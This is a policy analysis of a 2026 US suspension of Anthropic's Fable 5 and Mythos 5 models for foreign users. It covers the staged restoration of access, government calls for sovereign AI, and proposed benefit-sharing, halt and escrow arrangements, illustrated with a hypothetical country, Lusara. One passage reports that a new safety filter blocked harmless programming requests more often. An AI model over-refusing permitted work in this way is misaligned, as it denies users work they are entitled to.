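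Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised a concern and Anthropic failed to take it seriously. The administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. A Business Standard columnist thought the order might have been partly an attempt to pressure the company.

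Outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. For a country like Lusara, the possibility of a quarrel between the supplier and its own government is at least as worrying as a real security problem, because Lusara could promise never to misuse a model, accept every inspection, and still lose the service.

### What remained restricted

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps:

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
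|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to a small group of vetted organisations |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Allowed for listed American organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Back for a set of American organisations; foreign partners still waiting |
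| 10 September | Available worldwide | The European Union's cyber security agency is testing it |

More than 100 American companies and institutions were on the June list, according to a source in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). So for a few days the government allowed some use of the version with weaker safeguards while blocking the version designed for the public. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

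Accounts disagree about whether the restrictions on Mythos 5 were fully lifted. In a 30 June post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick announced that neither model needed a licence any longer. But ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* describes the restrictions as "mostly dropped", and Business Standard's columnist wrote that Mythos 5 remained restricted.

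Distinguishing the law from actual access resolves most of the disagreement. The licence requirement ended for both models on 30 June. But Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, and Anthropic at first restored access only for American organisations. In July, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also reported that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over partners abroad. A foreign security agency could therefore lack access to the model even though no published rule prohibited it.

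ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, did not get access to Mythos until September. Anthropic had offered it access in late May, but they were still negotiating the conditions when the order came, and ENISA then learned that it would not get access. By September, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it did not give to ENISA. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that Britain's AI Security Institute didn't get the new version either, according to a person familiar with the matter.

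The negotiations had been difficult before the American order, so the order does not explain the whole delay. Another supplier, OpenAI, moved much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

By late November Anthropic was offering *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations that applied through its verification programmes for security teams and biologists. This process is more regular than the summer's private negotiations, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

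### Who lost what

Fable's users lost access to the model after three days. Hardly any hospital or ministry could have built a service around it in that time, and the Atlantic Council's Yasmine Abdillahi likewise thought few institutions depended on either model. Customers could go back to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Neither Anthropic nor the American government seems to have published an estimate of the economic loss, but a rough calculation suggests that it was small. If going back to Opus 4.8 put all of Lusara six months behind, and AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, the loss would be about $600 million a year. Over eighteen days, that comes to about $30 million, or 0.025% of a year's output. This figure is too high, because it assumes that every Lusaran firm was already making full use of Fable.

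A few customers presumably lost much more than average. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cyber security and technology customers, and more than 80 cyber security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

The losses were potentially more serious for organisations that used Mythos to defend software. In early June Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for these organisations, from about 50 members to about 200 in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* lists Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries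 with new partners.

Australia's security agencies had received access to Mythos Preview, a version from April, about two weeks before the order. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that Washington had "pulled the plug" on them, but that version was only partly shut down. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, had confirmed they could still use it. Anthropic appeared to be deciding case by case and did not explain its criteria.

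It is still unclear whether Australia's agencies kept the preview. Even before the order, the home affairs minister's office had declined to give details of the country's access (Kate Chaney, *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness*, 2026). Canada's government had also received Mythos in early June.

Fable was slightly less useful when it returned on 1 July than it had been before the suspension. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company had promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models, a share of its computing power for testing, and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. Foreign customers had no part in these negotiations, although the results affect them.

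They would also have struggled to claim compensation. Many AI companies' standard contracts let the provider suspend the service when the law requires it, according to research at Queen Mary University of London described in the Solicitors Journal. The contracts often treat a government order as an event outside the provider's control, which excuses the provider from supplying the service, though the customer usually still has to pay. A large customer can sometimes negotiate advance notice, a lower fee if it has to use a weaker model, or the right to leave without a penalty. No contract can oblige an American company to break American law, so Lusara could at best negotiate compensation for losing a model.

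### What governments did afterwards

The suspension prompted extensive discussion of sovereign AI, much of it from people outside government. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call" in Rieger (2026), *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*. Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so he had a commercial reason to welcome such concern. The Australian Computer Society called for stronger domestic skills and capability but expected Australia to keep using foreign platforms.

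The Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* suggests that Australia pursue the more modest aim of influencing what happens to it, which doesn't require control over every part of the technology. Australia already has a memorandum with Anthropic. According to the Australian Government, it sets out the company's intent to support local researchers and work with the country's AI Safety Institute.

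Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether Britain's reliance on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical weakness. According to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, didn't directly address the security question. She said Britain should become strong in parts of the supply chain that "no one else can do without". That would give it something to withhold in return, as China has with rare earths.

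The governments had announced most of the money behind these statements before the suspension. Britain had set aside up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025, and shortly before the suspension it had launched the fund that invests in British AI companies. In 2024, Canada announced a C$2 billion plan for domestic computing power, and India's cabinet approved its national AI mission. India had also had an earlier warning, in July 2025, when Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned Indian oil refiner, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

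African governments had no part in the dispute and learned of it from the news. Their main AI plans predate it. The African Union adopted an AI strategy in 2024, and 54 states endorsed a declaration in April 2025 that treats computing power as a priority for the continent. Abdillahi estimates that building capacity this way could take five to ten years.

She considers several quicker options, each with a drawback. Governments could require AI companies to run their models in African data centres, but an American order would still bind the American company that owns them. Governments could buy from China as well, but they would then depend on two foreign powers. She thinks bargaining as a bloc is the most urgent step because governments could do it while Washington is still deciding who gets access. Bargaining would help most if the bloc had something suppliers wanted, such as a large market.

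The most substantial legal proposal, the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act, also predates the order. The European Commission published it days earlier, in early June. According to the Solicitors Journal, it would support AI research, particularly on cyber security, and expand data centres within the EU. It would also steer public bodies, and perhaps some private companies, towards European cloud providers. Existing EU programmes, national governments and private investors would fund it. The journal doubts whether Europe can create a thriving industry through laws and subsidies so late. EU laws of this size usually take well over a year to pass, so the suspension could still affect the final text.

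The Next Web reports that the French bank BNP Paribas and the developer Mistral were working on an alternative to Mythos before the suspension, because European institutions had struggled to get access to it.

The suspension gave supporters of existing plans a better argument, but there is little sign that it started those plans. That isn't surprising after six months. Ministers approved Ariane almost five years after NASA set conditions for launching Symphonie, and any new AI programme might be similarly slow to follow. It would also be hard to attribute to the suspension, since the chip rules, trade disputes and industrial ambition were pushing governments the same way.

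### Other limits on hosted access

OpenAI received no comparable order, but on 26 June it postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step and said it expected to widen access within weeks. For a Lusaran customer, a voluntary delay has much the same effect as an export control, but the customer may have no published rule to challenge.

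Companies also exclude customers on their own initiative. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by entities in China and other countries where it doesn't offer its models, wherever those companies operate. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A supplier may therefore accept a financial loss for what it regards as security reasons, which weakens the argument that Lusara's fees would keep the service running.

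The closest example of a lasting cut-off is OpenAI's withdrawal from China. In July 2024 it began blocking developers there from its API, which it had never officially offered in the country. Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) quickly offered those developers free usage and help with moving their software. Many could switch to domestic suppliers because China had its own model companies, which gained customers from the cut-off. Lusara would instead have to move to another foreign supplier or to an open-weight model.

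A Chinese supplier might not be dependable either. Business Standard's columnist cites reports from summer 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had met large technology companies to discuss restricting exports of their best models. Officials also reportedly wanted to limit who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Earlier that year, legal scholars had discussed a law that could confine the most advanced models to China or keep them from the public.

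This evidence is second-hand, the policy is still under discussion, and China has gained influence abroad by giving good models away. But if China did restrict new models, Lusara could keep running those it had already downloaded and would lose access to later versions. The second supplier, which makes dependence on the first tolerable, would then carry much the same risk as the first.

### What a longer cut-off would have tested

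The speed of the shutdown was evidence of American control. The order took effect within hours and reached friendly countries that had broken no agreement, whereas an export control on chips leaves existing chips running. Access to the public model, at least, recovered quickly. But both models were too new for their loss to show how well a country would cope after coming to depend on one.

A hospital that had used Fable for two years would have adjusted its software, staffing and procedures to it. Switching to another model might take a few days for drafting letters but many months for reading scans, because the hospital would first have to check the new model's accuracy. Some staff might also have lost the habit of doing the work themselves. A six-month suspension would have shown which services could switch, what the switch cost and which services stopped.

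Customers in June could still use Anthropic's older models and everything its competitors sold, so the suspension did not show what a wider one would do. If every American developer had cut off Lusara, the country would have turned to open-weight models a few months behind the frontier. It would have needed enough chips to run them for the whole economy, and an American government willing to cut off the models might well have restricted chips too.

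It is also unclear how many customers would have come back. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many left in June, and most had little reason to leave because of an 18-day suspension when its other models still worked. A company that had spent months moving to a competitor might not pay to move back. That would give the supplier's government a reason to keep a suspension short if customers had a good alternative.

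Americans had a strong interest in ending the June suspension because they had lost the models too. Nvidia and Adobe were among the companies that signed the open letter asking for the models to be restored. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users reliably, it could have cut off only them, and far fewer people with influence in Washington would probably have complained. The order in which access returned supports this view. American organisations got Mythos 5 back within two weeks, while ENISA waited until September for a model that Anthropic had first offered it in May.

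Lusara could test how exposed it is without waiting for another suspension. It could switch a few hospitals and one ministry to a second model for a fortnight, record what failed, and repeat the exercise as their use of AI grew. This would cost little compared with a national data centre, and the results would help the government decide how much independence was worth paying for.

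## What governments ask for and what proposed agreements offer

A government that knew how much harm a cut-off would do could decide how much reassurance to ask for. Governments make most of their requests about AI at the United Nations, where AI has quickly become a standard subject. In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised it, up from five in 2022 (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026).

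### What governments have asked for

The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, on safe AI for development, and China led the second, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. In the second, members encouraged technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase that leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse.

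The Assembly then set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. One of its four themes was closing AI divides through training and digital access (Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*). About 2,200 people from more than 100 countries took part (Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the chairs stressed moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, and noted calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and public institutions.

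South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, made similar requests in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026). It asked for energy, computing power, finance, digital skills and the ability to test AI systems, and for poorer countries to help set safety standards. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council in September that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere".

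At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration in favour of wider access to basic AI resources. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked at the summit for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI. Split among 130 countries, that would be about $23 million each, enough for roughly 740 H100 chips if none of the money went to buildings, electricity or staff.

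In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, China promised to help developing countries with infrastructure and encouraged open-source AI, so the plan was at least as much an offer as a request. A year later, delegates at a conference in Shanghai warned that advanced computing could become concentrated in rich economies, according to Chen's *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (2026).

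Governments ask for chips, skills, money and a say in the rules, as well as AI services. Frontier model weights are much less prominent in their requests. But "the capacity to develop AI" could mean many things. Lusara's government could mean adapting a model to the national language, which an NPT+ agreement could allow, or training a frontier model, which an agreement couldn't allow without defeating its purpose.

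These statements are also poor evidence of what a country would settle for. A foreign minister loses nothing by asking for computing power, skills and influence together, and governments rarely rank them in a text that more than a hundred of them can accept. Lusara's finance ministry might happily take cheap hosted access and spend the savings on roads. Hosted access can do a lot for growth but very little for technological self-determination, which Dennis and colleagues list alongside growth and development among the main motives for sharing AI's benefits.

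Surveys of companies show some unease about dependence. In 2025 the research company Gartner surveyed 241 technology executives in Western Europe, and 61% said geopolitics would increase their reliance on local or regional cloud providers. Bitkom, a German industry association, surveyed about 600 German companies the same year, and 78% thought Germany was too dependent on American cloud providers. Both surveys concern cloud computing in rich countries, so they are only indirect evidence about AI in a country like Lusara. Respondents can also easily call a country "too dependent" when the question doesn't mention what independence would cost. A more useful survey would ask officials to choose, at stated prices, between options such as a frontier model that a foreign government could switch off and an older one that it couldn't.

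### Five proposals

Several scholars have proposed agreements that would combine restrictions on AI with some form of sharing. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep high-risk systems from non-members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build advanced models and distribute them. Belfield, who proposed giving chips to states that accept inspections, also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together.

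*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, combines a share of the economic gains with technology transfer and controls on dangerous abilities. The most far-reaching proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. It aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

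| | What it withholds | What it supplies | What would keep the supply going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | High-risk models, chips and large-scale cloud computing, from non-members | Subsidised access, help adapting models, capacity to run them, training or cash | Members' promises to share |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Dangerous systems, and possibly membership for states likely to misuse AI | Suitable models at fair prices, with education and infrastructure | Contracts with developers, or models of its own |
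| Allied partnership | Advanced chips, from states without certified regulation | Chips for states that comply; a jointly built frontier model for the allies | A share in the project for allies, and compliance with inspections for others |
| Oxford framework | Dangerous abilities | A share of the economic gains, technology and skills | The particular sharing mechanisms that states adopt |
| Halt treaty | New large training runs, from everyone; AI chips, from non-members | Continued use of existing AI, and infrastructure for permitted uses | Inspections, and continued agreement between the United States and China |

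O'Keefe wants recipients to lead in deciding which benefits they get, because countries' needs differ. He admits that nobody is close to knowing what an attractive and fair arrangement would look like. He also warns that a badly designed one could let a state leave and keep the shared chips or weights. Chips in a Lusaran data centre would carry that risk, while cash and subsidised hosted access mostly avoid it.

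Ho and colleagues give three reasons why ordinary trade may not be enough. A company may neglect languages and conditions that matter little to its profits, charge more than poorer countries can pay, or, to prevent copying, restrict access so tightly that useful applications never appear. They point to Gavi, which has promised manufacturers in advance that it will buy vaccines for poorer countries.

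A similar promise might help with Lusara's language. Suppose that improving a model in that language costs $20 million and the developer expects to earn only $5 million from it. The Collaborative could promise to cover the gap by buying $15 million worth of service once the model passes an agreed test. But it would be buying from the same companies as everyone else, and an American order that stopped a company from serving foreigners could also cut off the Collaborative's members. A Collaborative that trained its own models would avoid this problem, but at enormous expense. Ho and colleagues also doubt that it would promote development effectively, because the obstacles are much more fundamental than a lack of access.

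Lusara could hardly afford full membership in the allied partnership. Belfield estimated that frontier training might require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment by 2030, while Lusara's economy produces $120 billion a year. Lusara would more likely be one of the states that receive chips in exchange for following the rules. If the allies trained their models in highly secure facilities, as Belfield suggests, even the smaller allies would probably use the models through hosted access.

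The Oxford framework includes both technology transfer and non-proliferation, so how well it works depends on whether the two can be kept separate. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), by Wiaterek and Snoeij, who also co-wrote the framework, distinguishes benefits that spread through the market from those that are shared deliberately. Lusara would get most of its AI through the market. An agreement that guaranteed only deliberately shared benefits would not have helped the paying customers who lost access to Fable in June.

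### A halt for everyone

Most of these proposals let a leading group continue and compensate the rest. Scher and colleagues would stop the leaders as well, and they expect the halt might have to last for decades. Everyone, including Americans and Chinese, would then go without the benefits of the models that nobody builds, and this would replace the exclusion of some states from new AI as the main drawback.

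The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that many, and GPT-4, by Belfield's figure, about 20 times. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ calculations, and any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

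Lusara's university could still do most of what it wants. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of the national language would take about 4.2 × 10²¹ calculations, at six per parameter for every token. That needs no approval, and 16 H100s running at half their top speed could finish in about six days. The same chips would need four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But the 3,200 chips that Lusara might want for software agents could reach it in about a week, so inspectors would have to watch the national data centre closely.

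The halt would stop Lusara from falling further behind, but might also prevent it from catching up. Open-weight developers, now a few months behind the frontier, couldn't train larger models to close the gap. Lusara would therefore depend on the companies with the best existing models to publish the weights or keep offering the service.

People disagree about how much the world would lose from a ban on large training runs. One argument that the loss would be small is that most people don't yet use existing AI, and companies that do are still learning how. The World Bank said in August that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, but only if they quickly improved their electricity, internet connections and skills. The ban would not prevent those improvements. Scher and colleagues also want to allow specialised AI, such as self-driving cars, to keep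 improving.

A halt could cause a large loss because existing models will eventually have had most of their effect. Suppose that continued progress would add one percentage point to growth every year, while existing models alone would add that much for only five years. After 20 years, output would be about 14% lower with a halt than without one, or about 36% lower if the gain were three points a year. Some people would also die of diseases that better models might have helped to cure, and lifting the halt later would not help them.

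Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies it. In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones found that how much risk is worth taking depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are already rich. If they value it little, even very fast growth isn't worth a small risk of extinction. But if AI would also greatly lengthen lives, people might rationally accept more risk, because they would be weighing the possible loss of life against longer lives. So estimates of lost output alone can't determine whether the treaty is worthwhile.

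The leading states would have the most to lose from a halt, so the problem is persuading them rather than, as is usual, the states excluded from a technology. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that there isn't yet the political will for such a treaty. President Trump told the UN in September that the dangers of AI were vastly overblown.

Compensating Lusara might be easier if AI development were halted, since its competitors would also have to do without new models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which examines several futures for AI, predicts that AI would still have benefits worth sharing in that case.

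Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run. Once such a model exists, they say, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities as Critical. That rating doesn't necessarily mean the model could cause a catastrophe, but a treaty signed now would probably need to decide who may use the strongest existing models, and Lusara could be excluded again.

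### Where offers and demands differ

Requests for skills and money are the easiest to meet, since neither poses much of a security risk. But O'Keefe warns that international arms control bodies have always struggled for funds, and his proposed agreement would also need a large budget.

Some Americans hope that useful services will reduce demand for chips. CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States help develop practical AI applications and make them available abroad, partly to reduce other countries' desire for their own frontier computing. Dennis and colleagues report that people now associated with the Trump administration saw access to American AI as a way to counter rivals' influence. A good medical application might well persuade Lusara's health minister that the country doesn't need a large data centre, but it wouldn't answer the complaint about being a mere user. A supplier that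 openly seeks influence also gives its customers a reason to want an alternative.

Giving other states a say in the rules should require few resources, but the states that control the technology would have to share decisions. O'Keefe wants recipient states represented from the beginning, and would add procedures to limit unilateral action by the more powerful members. Under the halt treaty, the executive council would at first consist of only the United States and China, each of which could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other states with enough power or leverage might join later, but Lusara probably wouldn't.

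The UN gives Lusara a voice but no control over suppliers. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing AI governance efforts. The proposal could help countries other than the US and China bargain together and agree on technical standards that let their systems work together, but it wouldn't counter American and Chinese dominance.

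A remedy is harder to find for a recipient whose supplier breaks its promise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes among its open research questions what other states can do if the party that controls AI development breaks an agreement. O'Keefe's main penalty is expulsion, which would cut a state off from frontier chips and models. This would punish Lusara severely, but expelling the United States would mostly hurt everyone else, because it makes the models and its companies design the chips.

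*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related proposal, in which an organisation would certify whether states follow international standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with the others. Losing access to large foreign markets might matter even to a leading state if enough of its customers acted together. The same rule would make refusing to sign much more expensive for a small state. Lusara might then join a bad agreement because staying out was worse, so the great powers could infer little from its signature about whether it was satisfied.

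### Guarantees against a cut-off

If two suppliers each had a 5% chance of cutting Lusara off in a given year, and their decisions were independent, Lusara would lose both in the same year only about once every 400 years. But two American companies aren't independent, because a single US government order could stop both. An American and a Chinese supplier would give better protection, but competition between them could weaken the agreement's restrictions.

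Even with two suppliers, Lusara could turn to the second quickly only if its software worked with both. The technical standards discussed in Geneva might therefore protect Lusara more than they first appear to.

A supplier could place an encrypted copy of a model's weights in escrow with a neutral body, which would release it if the supplier stopped the service without good cause. To avoid trusting one keeper, the supplier could split the key among seven trustees so that any four could unlock the copy together. A government that wanted to prevent the release would have to persuade four trustees to refuse, and a thief would have to corrupt four. Lowering the threshold to three would make the release harder to block, because five trustees would have to refuse, but it would also make the weights easier to steal, because a thief would have to corrupt only three.

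The neutral body could instead run the model itself, so that Lusara never receives the weights. A basic service for a country of Lusara's size takes about 320 chips at DeepSeek's efficiency, so a reserve for ten such countries would need about 3,200. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the reserve's chips would cost about $100 million, less than the $150 million raised for the uranium fuel bank. But the chips would be out of date within a few years, and heavy use of software agents could require ten times as many.

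**Hosting in the recipient's country.** A data centre in Lusara would give its government something to seize if the supplier broke its promise. A company with $100 million of chips in the country has a reason to keep serving its customers there. The threat of seizure might not deter another government from ordering a cut-off, though, because the company would bear the loss. The data centre would also bring the model's weights within reach of Lusara's intelligence service and any foreign service with agents there.

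*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes the World Trade Organization (WTO) as one model for fair access to computing power, data, algorithms and chips. The WTO lets a state that wins a case retaliate against one that refuses to comply, but this right can be of limited use to a small country. Antigua and Barbuda, which has fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against the United States over restrictions on its online gambling companies. In 2007 arbitrators capped the retaliation at $21 million a year, which Antigua could take by suspending its protection of American copyrights and other intellectual property. Antigua did not do so, and the two countries were still arguing over a settlement more than a decade later.

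WTO rules also contain an exception for essential security interests, and the United States maintains that it alone can judge when its security is at stake. An AI agreement would need a similar exception. If someone found that a model could help ordinary criminals make a nerve agent, Lusara's neighbours would want the supplier to switch the model off immediately. But the June order also claimed a security purpose, so a supplier's government could use the exception to justify almost any cut-off.

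A narrower promise might work better. The supplier could still suspend its newest model at once, but it would agree to leave an older one running. It would also agree to restore the new model after, say, 14 days unless an independent panel approved a longer suspension. This would have suited most of Fable's customers in June, since they could return to Opus 4.8. Lusara would lose a few months of progress instead of its whole service. The supplier would also take a risk, because it would have to keep the older model running until the panel met, even if that model turned out to have a dangerous flaw.
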